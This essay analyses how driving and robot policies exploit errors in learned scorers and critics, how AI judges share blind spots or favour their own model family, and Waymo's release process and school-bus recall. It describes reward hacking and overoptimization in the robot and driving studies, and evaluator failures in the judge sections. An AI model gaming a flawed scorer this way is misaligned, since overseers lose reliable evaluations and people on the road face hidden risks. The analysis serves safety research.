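*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) introduces TOAD, which starts from a driver's chosen plan and generates 64 variations of its acceleration and steering. TOAD keeps the eight that a learned scorer rates highest, generates new variations around them and repeats this several times. On a difficult NAVSIM test, the driver DrivoR scores 54.6 out of 100 by itself. TOAD raised this to 56.3 when it used DrivoR's own scorer, but lowered it to 24.7 when it used the scorer from another driver, GTRS-A.

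The GTRS-A scorer had learned to score a fixed list of plans, so it had no training on the new plans the search produced. DrivoR's scorer had learned from plans that a driver generated freely, which the researchers suggest is why it remained reliable. But even with this scorer, more than about five rounds of search made the chosen plans worse.

In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) took six drivers' lists of 64 plans for each scene and added 960 more plans to each list. The best plan on the longer list was on average 0.2 to 1.5 PDMS points better, depending on the driver, but the plan that a single learned scorer picked was on average 1.5 to 1.9 points worse. The extra plans included more good options, but also more bad ones that the scorer overrated.

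### A robot that stopped opening the drawer

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, November 2026), a robot-planning study, measured the harm in more detail. It used simulated robots, not cars. Two were walking figures, and the others were arms that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window.

Each robot began with a policy that copied good behaviour. At every step, the planner took the policy's plan, made 256 variations by adding random noise, and scored them with a learned scorer. It then averaged the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carried out the first action of the averaged plan. A setting called temperature controlled how strongly the average favoured high scores. At a high temperature all the plans counted almost equally, while at a low one nearly all the weight went to the top plan. The scorer had learned from pairs of clips labelled to show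 which was better.

One of the researchers labelled 300 pairs for the drawer task without knowing the true ranking. The scorer trained on them agreed with 97% of the labels held back for testing, the highest of any scorer in the study. But when the robot searched hard using this scorer, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The robot's true return, the total reward for what it actually did, was 216. Without the search, the copied policy scored 898 and opened the drawer every time, so searching lowered the return by 76%. With a perfect scorer, the same search reached 1,090.

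In the tasks where search did harm, the scorers still got 75% to 97% of held-back labels right, so this accuracy was not a useful warning. Accuracy on the planner's own plans was more informative. Another drawer scorer got 88% of the held-back labels right, but its ranking of the 256 plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true ranking. The held-back pairs included many easy comparisons, while the planner had to distinguish plans that differed only slightly. The person who labelled the drawer clips marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. When the researchers ranked every pair by true return, including those 55, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs.

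More labels didn't reliably solve the problem. With 2,000 simulated labels instead of 500, search no longer hurt performance on the drawer task, but it still cut the return on the plate task from 977 to 319. On the window task, search helped at every number of labels tested.

### How wrong a predicted gain can be

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how far the scorer can mislead the planner in a single choice. Suppose there are N plans. Before the search, each has a weight of 1/N. The search changes the weight of plan i to wᵢ/N, where the average of all the wᵢ is 1. If plan i has true value Jᵢ and the scorer's error on it is eᵢ, the score is Jᵢ + eᵢ. The gain that the scorer predicts is then

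(1/N) · Σ (wᵢ − 1) · (Jᵢ + eᵢ)

and the true gain is the same expression without eᵢ. Subtracting one from the other leaves

(1/N) · Σ (wᵢ − 1) · eᵢ

Because the terms (wᵢ − 1) add up to zero, an error shared by all the plans cancels out, and each eᵢ can be replaced by its difference from the average error ē. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, then gives

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ s · σ

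where s = √[(1/N) · Σ (wᵢ − 1)²] and σ = √[(1/N) · Σ (eᵢ − ē)²]. The distance s measures how far the search has moved the weights, and σ is the spread of the scorer's errors.

If the planner puts all its weight on the best of 256 plans, one wᵢ is 256 and the other 255 are 0, so

s = √[(255² + 255) / 256] = √255 ≈ 16

An error spread of 0.5 points therefore allows the predicted gain to be wrong by 8 points. This can happen if the scorer overrates one plan by 8 points and scores the other 255 (99.6% of the plans) perfectly. The planner will pick the overrated plan if the error is large enough to put it on top.

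A less intensive search has a smaller worst case. The next table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 point and that errors have a spread of 0.5 points.

| Plans that share the weight equally | Distance moved | Predicted gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best 1 of 256 | 16 | 2.8 | 8.0 | None |
| The best 16 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | About 0 |
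| The best 128 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The predicted gain is largest with the hardest search, but that search doesn't guarantee any gain. If the errors are spread as widely as the scores, even the gentlest search can't guarantee one.

The same mathematics applies to a driver that picks from a list of plans. For the best of DrivoR's 64 plans, the distance is about 8. But the bound describes the worst case, and typical errors do much less harm. It also covers only one choice at a time, so it doesn't limit the errors that build up as a driver keeps replanning. To use the bound, engineers need to know the spread of errors on the plans the driver is choosing from, which they can't learn from accuracy on old logs.

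### When success and failure rise together

Overoptimization can go unnoticed even when the robot gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a cabinet's middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a learned critic that watches video. Training raised the arm's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which it failed and opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points. When the researchers based the reward on whether the arm actually opened the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be due to chance.

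The same thing happened with a physical robot arm. It opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the true result.

The critic had looked accurate because most failures were obvious. It gave a success a higher score than a failure 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong drawer this fell to 54%. Training with a KL penalty pushes the probability of each outcome towards

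new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The arm started with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures. Suppose the critic gives these scores of 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1, and β is 0.3. The new shares are then about 41%, 28% and 31%. Both successes and wrong drawers become more common because both score well above the other failures, even though successes score highest.

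A driving critic could have the same weakness. If it gives low scores to stalling and swerving but a high score to passing a stopped school bus smoothly, training may increase both good driving and illegal passes. Engineers can check for this before training by sorting the existing driver's failures into types and comparing each type's score with the scores of the outcomes it could replace. A type that scores higher is likely to become more common. This prediction held in all nine robot studies where the researchers tried it.

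### Closing the gaps in the score

If engineers know what a score misses, they can add it. The search in TOAD's first version ignored driving direction, and Zhu and colleagues found that the plans it rated highest went the wrong way more often. A later version includes direction in its score, and its search slightly improved how well plans followed the correct direction.

The robot researchers corrected Robometer without new labels. They edited the video so that objects the instruction didn't mention stayed where they had started, then scored it again. Opening the wrong drawer no longer counted as progress, and training with the corrected score raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points.

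A repaired score may fail again if the driver trains on it for longer. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), most repaired scores kept working, but in a glucose-monitoring simulation the policy got worse when it trained for much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair used.

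### Limiting the search and using several scorers

Engineers can't list every gap, so they also need ways to limit the damage from unknown ones. Bakshi and Bose compared several such methods on their simulated robots. The table shows the true return, where higher is better.

| Method | Drawer, 500 simulated labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
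| Hard search, one scorer | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble of five scorers | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search limited by a check on 100 pairs | 840 | 852 | 959 |
| Hard search, perfect scorer | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

The method that limits the search first measures how well the scorer ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own plans. It uses the result to estimate the spread of the scorer's errors, then searches only as much as the bound justifies. This prevented harm by giving up most of the possible improvement. The robot succeeded in all 50 runs on each of these tasks, but its return was still lower than the copied policy's, and with human labels the method did not search at all.

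In TOAD, the main limit is a penalty for moving away from the driver's original plan. Removing the penalty lowered DrivoR's score by 4.5 points on a small validation set.

An ensemble is a group of scorers trained separately. The cautious version lowers a plan's score when the scorers disagree about it. This helped a lot on the drawer with simulated labels, slightly with human labels, and not at all on the plate. Scorers that learn from the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, which cause no disagreement. In this study, the true spread of errors was up to 2.8 times as large as their disagreement indicated.

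### Labelling what the new driver does

A critic is least reliable on behaviour it hasn't seen, so engineers can collect judgements of the new driver's behaviour and retrain the critic on them. This was the most effective remedy Bakshi and Bose tried. They kept the total at 500 labels for the drawer but used half of them on runs produced by the planner itself, and the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834. Adding the cautious ensemble raised it to 975, which was better than the copied policy and about as good as using 2,000 labels from the original data.

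The critic has to be updated repeatedly, because each retrained driver can expose new errors in it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization in language models tended to decrease over successive rounds of new feedback, though the gains shrank with each round. Restarting each round from the original model was reliable, while models started from other points often failed to recover from early overoptimization. A company that always retrains its latest driver may therefore carry over behavior that an earlier critic wrongly rewarded.

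Waymo's outer loop could supply suitable examples, because its logs come from the current driver. But they help with this problem only if the labels come from people or other independent evidence. If the old critic labels the logs, the new critic will learn the old one's mistakes. The logs also become available only after the new driver is on public roads, so engineers would have to label its simulated rollouts to get examples sooner.

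### A second evaluator

Another remedy is to accept a change only if a second evaluator also rates it higher. When the GTRS-A scorer misled TOAD's search, Xu and colleagues added two safeguards. The search stopped early if the scorer's confidence fell, and the driver used the new plan only if its own scorer, which hadn't guided the search, also rated it higher. The score recovered from 24.7 to 54.2. As with the robots, the safeguards prevented nearly all of the loss but produced no gain, since DrivoR scores 54.6 without any search.

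Using two scorers instead of one to choose from the longer lists of plans in *DriveTTO* recovered 1.5 to 2.3 points, roughly what had been lost by adding the extra plans. The full system accepts most of its changes only if both scorers predict an improvement. On NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, it rescued about 102 of the 198 plans that had scored zero, but caused 41 new zeros. Both scorers can be wrong about the same plan, and a search guided by both will tend to find such cases. Rao and colleagues also tried a stricter check earlier in the search, which reduced the number of scenes that lost more than 20 points from 118 to 52 but halved the number of rescued plans. They chose some of their settings using the test scenes, so the results may be a little too favourable.

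An evaluator that isn't used in training or search is harder to exploit, because the driver isn't rewarded for scoring well on it. It should also come from a different source of judgement. When Bakshi and Bose had the person who labelled the scorer's training data also judge the 100 pairs used to check the scorer, the check overestimated the scorer's reliability, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher judged the pairs, the drawer opened in all 10. This comparison involved only two people and one task, but it fits the mathematics, since a check can't reveal a mistake that the checker shares.

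For a driverless fleet, the separate evaluator could be a panel of people, or rules that the reward leaves out, such as the measures of wrong-way driving and zigzagging that revealed the changes in ReCogDrive-2B. It needs to stay separate, because if engineers keep retraining the driver until it passes the second evaluation, they are optimizing for that evaluation too, only more slowly.

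## Errors that the driver and its critic share

A critic can misjudge the same scenes as the driver even if the driver isn't trained on the critic's scores. In an invented example, a car overtakes a cyclist towing a low child trailer. The driver doesn't recognise the trailer and leaves too little room. If the critic was built from the same foundation model and trained on the same recordings, it may also fail to recognise the trailer and score the pass as normal. A simulator that rebuilds the scene from the objects the driver recognised leaves the trailer out too.

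A shared blind spot is a kind of situation that the driver handles badly and its critic also misjudges. Waymo builds its driver, simulator and critic from one foundation model, but it hasn't published how often the driver and critic are wrong together. The best measurements of shared errors come from studies of language models.

### How many faults go unseen

The rate of undetected faults is

P(fault and missed) = P(fault) × P(missed | fault)

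where the last term is the critic's miss rate on the faults this driver makes. If the driver makes one fault in 10,000 situations and the critic misses 10% of them, 1 situation in 100,000 contains a fault that nobody sees. If the critic misses 60%, the figure is 6 in 100,000.

The same critic could have a low or high miss rate, depending on whose faults engineers test it on. Suppose it misses 10% of the faults in a set of human near-collisions. Engineers then test it on 80 faults by the company's automated driver. In 30 of them, the driver read the scene correctly but chose badly, and the critic misses 3, again 10%. In the other 50, the driver misread the scene. The critic misreads 45 of those scenes in the same way, so it misses those faults too. In total, it misses 48 of the 80 faults, or 60%.

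Measuring the miss rate takes a lot of driving, because only the faults count towards the sample. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives an example in which 100,000 images contain only about 200 safety-related failures. A detector catches 85 of the 200 (42.5%), but the paper uses a rate of only 30%, which the sample supports with 99.99% confidence. To measure a driving critic's miss rate, engineers would also have to find the failures without the critic's help.

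The miss rate can also rise while the critic stays the same. Suppose a driver has 100 faults and the critic can't recognise 10 of them, so its miss rate is 10%. If each round of retraining removes half of the faults that the critic does recognise, about 6 of those 90 remain after four rounds, along with all 10 of the others. The number of faults the critic can recognise has fallen by 94%, but the total has fallen by 84%, and the critic now misses more than 60% of the remaining faults.

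### Using the same critic twice

If two independent checks each missed 10% of faults, together they would miss only 1%. Running the same critic twice removes some random errors, but a critic that doesn't recognise trailers will miss them every time.

Waymo's critic can verify that a fix has removed a fault it can detect, but this check can't help with faults the critic never flagged, because they have no fixes to verify.

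A fix can also replace a fault that the critic detects with one that it misses. In another version of the trailer example, the car detects the trailer late and brakes hard, and the critic flags the braking. Engineers then train two candidate fixes. With the first, the car moves over earlier and gives the trailer more room. With the second, the car no longer reacts to the trailer, so it passes smoothly but much too close. A critic that can't recognise the trailer will judge that both fixes cured the hard braking, and it may score the second higher because the car stays nearer the centre of its lane.

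### Judges that favour their own family

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of another. Researchers can compare the judge's verdicts with known answers or human opinion, which makes shared errors much easier to measure than in driving.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that GPT-4 favoured its own answers. They linked this to familiarity, because models rated text they could easily predict more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each rating with a trusted rating of the same answer.

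Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, addressed this problem by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. They used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No judge rated text it had written. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the available support from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families did better with their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

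Simply comparing each judge's ratings of its own family and the others would have misleadingly shown a 16-point bias for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen's answers were better on average and Yi's were worse. The advantage that judges gave their own family did not shrink when the researchers controlled for blind human ratings. It shrank by 61% when they controlled for familiarity, though they don't claim that familiarity causes it.

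Hiding the author's name does little to stop a judge from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with the names hidden. Showing the names reduced the effect by about 8%.

A driving critic might likewise give higher scores to paths to which its foundation model assigns high probability, and a driver derived from the same model will tend to produce such paths. Nobody seems to have tested this.

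A critic's job is closer to checking whether an answer is correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker helps by

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If 60% of a model's answers are correct, and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker in another model family. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Across pairs of different models, the checker accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

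### Models that fail together

Models can share errors without being biased in anyone's favour. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. The figure was 97% for two Llama models, one of which Meta had built on a model closely related to the other. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

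Some apparent errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, and in six of those seven the official answer was wrong or another option was also correct. But according to the paper, most of the 160 questions had a single correct answer.

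Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between the errors of n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

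n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The correct answer here was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each had to pick the better of two answers, and the three were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges have the same error rate p, the chance that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

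p + ρ · (1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60

So a judge that is wrong about 8% of all pairs is wrong about roughly 60% of the pairs that another judge got wrong. This is similar to the jump from 10% to 60% in the driving example, although that example compares a driver and a critic instead of two judges. Hard questions don't seem to explain the shared errors, because the correlation among six leading models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each pair was for weaker models.

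Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

### What is known about driving

No published study seems to have measured how often a critic misses the faults of a driver built from the same model. Song and colleagues tested DriveCritic on paths from human drivers and from a fixed list, so its 76% agreement with the test labels doesn't show how well it would judge a related driver. Accounts also differ on who made those labels. Song and colleagues write that their main author did, while Sun and colleagues, who reused the labels to test DriveJudge, write that GPT-4 made them and people checked them. If a language model did make them, some of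 the critics' agreement with the labels could come from shared mistakes.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) trained a separate model to predict when a driving model would fail, so that a person could take over. The separate model predicted failures much better than a method based on the driving model's own uncertainty. Such a model can learn a driving model's weaknesses if it has examples of that driving model's failures to train on.

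The closest measurement of shared errors comes from *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021), which used simple images such as handwritten characters. The networks had separate training data, different designs and different starting weights, yet their errors still had a correlation of about 0.60. If two such networks were each wrong on 1% of images, both would be wrong on about 0.6%, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. A special training method could remove the correlation, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

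A company with access to two foundation models could test this by building a driver and a critic from each. People would first find faults in both drivers' logs without using either critic, which would be most of the work. Both critics would then judge every fault. If a critic missed 3 of the other driver's 30 faults but 18 of its own driver's 30, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

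### "Grading its own homework"

Waymo wrote in August 2026 that without "a robust and discerning Critic" the driver risks "grading its own homework." A separate critic reduces that risk because it has its own training and a different task. It can detect that the driver braked too late even if the driver rated its own plan highly. But there is less reason to expect it to catch mistakes that the driver and critic both inherit from their foundation model.

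Waymo presents the shared model as an advantage. The model's structured outputs, such as object positions, give the critic what Waymo calls "strong verifiable feedback signals". The critic is also fine-tuned separately and can see how each scene ended, and either difference could make its errors more independent of the driver's.

Fine-tuning the driver and the critic separately probably does the least to reduce the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model in the same way, changing only the random seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and the second judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges. When they fine-tuned judges based on three different models, the average correlation fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. But all these judges learned the same task, and fine-tuning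 may separate the errors of a driver and a critic more because they learn different tasks.

Later frames can expose perception errors, as when the object mistaken for a signpost started walking, but only if the critic recognises the object at some point in the clip. If the foundation model never learned what a child trailer looks like, later frames won't help.

Knowing what happened next can also bias a model. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, asked a model to explain the right action in a driving scene, with or without being shown the path the car took. Human raters found severe hallucinations in 29% of the explanations written without the path and 50% of those written with it. In one case, the model justified a turn by inventing a mandatory-turn sign. A critic that sees the car's path first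 might invent reasons for bad driving in the same way.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues make the model commit to a decision before it sees any paths. They tested this by asking models to pick the recorded path from a list of similar ones in 500 difficult scenes. Qwen3-VL-8B picked correctly 28.1% of the time when it saw the list from the start and 56.6% when it had to decide on a plan first. For Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 34.0% and 65.6%. A critic could work in the same order, using the frames before the event to decide what the car should do and only then looking at what it did.

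Structured outputs let ordinary software do part of the judging. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic, and less for questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Measuring the gap between two objects resembles the mathematics, while recognising a trailer resembles the questions of fact. If a bicycle is 1.2 metres from the car and its trailer sticks out 30 centimetres further, the real gap is 0.9 metres. But if the object list contains only the bicycle, software will correctly calculate from that list that the gap exceeds a limit of 1 metre. The calculation, like rule checks on fleet logs, depends on the quality of the position data.

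### The onboard validation layer

The validation layer in Waymo's cars checks every path the driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that fail. Waymo calls this layer independent. It can catch some errors that the driver makes after perceiving the scene correctly, such as planning a path through a car it has detected.

It is less clear whether the layer is independent of the driver's perception. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, and its December 2025 post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the foundation model's outputs. According to the post, the model's structured outputs also help make validation in the car possible. At least some of the layer's information therefore seems to come from the model whose plans it checks. If that information includes the list of objects, the layer will miss the trailer too. The layer also has to decide before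 the car moves, without the critic's hindsight.

Engineers could test the critic by simulating the paths that the layer blocks and counting how many the critic rates as good driving. Waymo doesn't say whether it does this.

### Evidence from other sources

Raw sensor readings are the easiest outside evidence to get. Software can count the lidar points that came within a metre of the car without first deciding which objects they belong to. The trailer would set off this check even if no model had recognised it. Spray, leaves and kerbs would also set it off, causing many false alarms. Gottschalk and colleagues found that giving networks different views of an object, to imitate different sensors, reduced the similarity of their errors more than training them separately did, though the errors were still far from independent.

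Riders and residents can see bad driving without any software. A parent at a bus stop can recognise an illegal pass, and the cyclist can report the car that came too close to the trailer. But a rider looking at a phone won't notice a close pass.

A crash is strong evidence of a flaw even if the driver and its critic both judged the driving safe, but it comes only after the flaw has caused harm, and the worst crashes are rare. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that Germany had about one road death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show that its rate was lower. At 4 million miles a week, this would take more than two years, and the driver would change many times in that period. Minor collisions are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner.

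Lu and colleagues' results support using another company's model as the critic, but Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly between leading language models from different companies (0.42) as between models from the same company (0.40). An outside critic may therefore remove the bias towards a model's own family but not the errors that all good models make. Driving models might differ from one another more than language models do, because each company trains on data from its own sensors and streets, but they will differ less if they all start from models trained on the same web pages.

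Weaker models' errors barely correlated with those of the leading models (0.07), but the weaker models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. A weaker but different critic may therefore be more useful for choosing which clips people review than for voting on the verdict.

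Human reviewers' errors are more independent of one another than models' errors are. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. But people are inconsistent. Awuni and colleagues excluded one of their three annotators for poor quality, and the other two agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Several people should therefore judge each clip, without knowing the critic's score. They should watch the camera footage, because a reconstruction drawn from the model's list of objects would hide the trailer from them too.

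Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. For a fleet, these examples could be faults that riders, raw sensor checks or human reviewers found without the critic. Engineers should calculate the critic's miss rate separately for each source, because the critic will probably do best on the conspicuous faults that riders report. The same bias distorts capture-recapture estimates.

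## The release decision and the record on public roads

After a candidate fix passes its simulated tests, people at the company still have to decide whether to put it on the road. Waymo has published an outline of how it decides, but not the results of any particular review. Regulators' documents show how some of its releases turned out.

### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) treats approval as a risk assessment. Reviewers estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all the engineering and testing, and judge whether it is acceptably low. Waymo uses twelve acceptance criteria to make this judgment. According to *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's blog post about the paper, the company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicles.

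According to the post, the criteria together check four things. Waymo does not say whether the critic's results count towards any of them, so the right-hand column below shows only where they could.

| What the criteria check | What a critic could contribute |
|---|---|
| The driver meets its stated requirements | Counts of broken traffic rules in simulation |
| It performs well in the places and uses planned for it | Scores for ordinary driving there, compared with the old driver's |
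| Waymo has reduced the known risks | Verdicts on rollouts of faults flagged earlier |
| Monitoring is in place to catch new risks | Flags from the fleet log after release |

The critic's scores are weak evidence in the first three rows if the driver was trained on them. Waymo says that no single measure is enough and that it combines numbers with qualitative judgement.

Two internal bodies, the Safety Framework Steering Committee and the Safety Board, help keep the residual risk within targets set in advance. Setting the targets first stops a committee from choosing one that the results already meet. The post doesn't give the targets. A journal version of the paper, Favaro's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2026), warns that the criteria depend on good safety management in the rest of the company.

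### An attentive human as the yardstick

Waymo also compares its driver with a model of a human driver in situations where a crash is imminent. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the procedure. Engineers choose scenarios for the area where the cars will drive and run the candidate release through them in simulation. They measure collisions and the risk of serious injury in each scenario, then compare the combined results with the acceptance criteria. They also report which scenarios are new, so that an easier test isn't mistaken for a better release.

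Waymo takes the scenarios from human crash records, its own driving and expert knowledge. Engineers often stage one on a closed track, record it, and then change the other road users' speeds or positions in simulation until avoiding a crash takes urgent action.

The human model from 2022 is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It simulates how a driver who is watching the road, and is neither sleepy nor drunk, would respond to the hazard, and whether that driver would have crashed and how badly. Nobody drives this attentively all the time, so NIEON is a demanding benchmark. Waymo says its driver does as well as NIEON or better across the scenarios as a whole, but it may still do worse in individual scenarios.

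Waymo used a model of an attentive human to defend its automated driver after a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph.

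That difference amounts to about a quarter of a second of reaction time, if both drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 3.2 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.2. At 17 mph, a car covers the other 2 metres in about a quarter of a second, so a model human who reacted that much sooner would have done as well as the car.

The comparison also seems to start both drivers at 17 mph. A careful person might already have slowed down on seeing a school, other children and double-parked cars. Under the same assumptions, a person driving at 12 mph with the same reaction time would have stopped before reaching the child. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into the crash, and Blad reports that it covers how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

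Waymo's newer model, the Reference Driver, is better suited to this question. Earlier models simulated only the last-second reaction, according to MotorBox's *Waymo vuole dimostrare che i suoi robotaxi sono più sicuri degli umani*, while the Reference Driver simulates the whole sequence that leads to a conflict, including the driver's surprise. It uses a theory called active inference, in which a driver keeps imagining what might happen next and acts to reach a safe, predictable outcome. In the textbook form of the theory, the driver chooses the plan with the lowest value of

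(how far the likely outcomes are from what the driver wants) − (how much the driver expects to learn)

Slowing beside a double-parked SUV improves both terms, because it makes a collision less likely and gives the driver more time to see who is behind the SUV. The model can therefore produce cautious driving before any hazard appears. Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, adds that the model includes human limits, such as the 0.2 seconds it takes to move a foot between pedals.

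Waymo offers the model's code for non-commercial academic use, so outside researchers can check whether the model behaves like a person. They would also need the Waymo Driver and the scenarios to repeat Waymo's comparison.

A test that counts collisions and injuries can also miss illegal driving. A car that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody scores as well as a car that waits.

### Releasing in stages

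A company can put a new release on a few cars first and watch for problems. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says monitoring shows whether the cars meet the measures Waymo based its approval on.

A small first stage of a rollout can miss a rare fault. Waymo issued a software release on 20 August 2025 and deployed it broadly in mid-September. It later linked 12 traffic citations, issued over about seven weeks, to a school-bus fault in that release. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If 5% of the cars had tried the release for four weeks, they would have driven 400,000 miles and received about a third of a citation on average. Staged release works better for common faults, or when engineers search the first cars' logs for events that nobody has reported.

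### Cars that passed stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The August release made some Waymo cars drive on to avoid blocking a priority vehicle, such as the bus itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filled in, attributes this to a change in how the driving software predicted other road users' intentions. The feature that makes the cars move out of the way already existed before the release.

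Most of the dates below come from federal documents. The counts from Austin, Texas, come from its school district, as reported in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

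| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the fault |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later links to the fault |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo cars receive the 12 linked citations |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to deploy a hotfix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix across the fleet |
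| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving at school-run times |
| 1 December | Austin reports a 20th citation |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December, 12 January 2026 | Four more violations bring Austin's count to 24 |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens an investigation |
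| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Published counts vary a little. Blad gives 23 incidents for Austin in late January, and the NTSB mentions another there on 14 January. In Atlanta, the school district knew of six cases in early December and nine by late January.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) began with a media report from Atlanta. On 22 September a car stopped for a bus, then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo's first known event has the same date, but in that account the car slowed to 5 mph, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same event.

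#### Where the process could have failed

The clearest failure was in checking for regressions, because the fault appeared only with the August release. Waymo's tests may have lacked a scenario in which the software classifies the car as blocking the bus. They may have included one that didn't reproduce the behaviour, or an evaluator may have accepted the behaviour. The recall report doesn't specify which of these happened, and it doesn't mention the critic.

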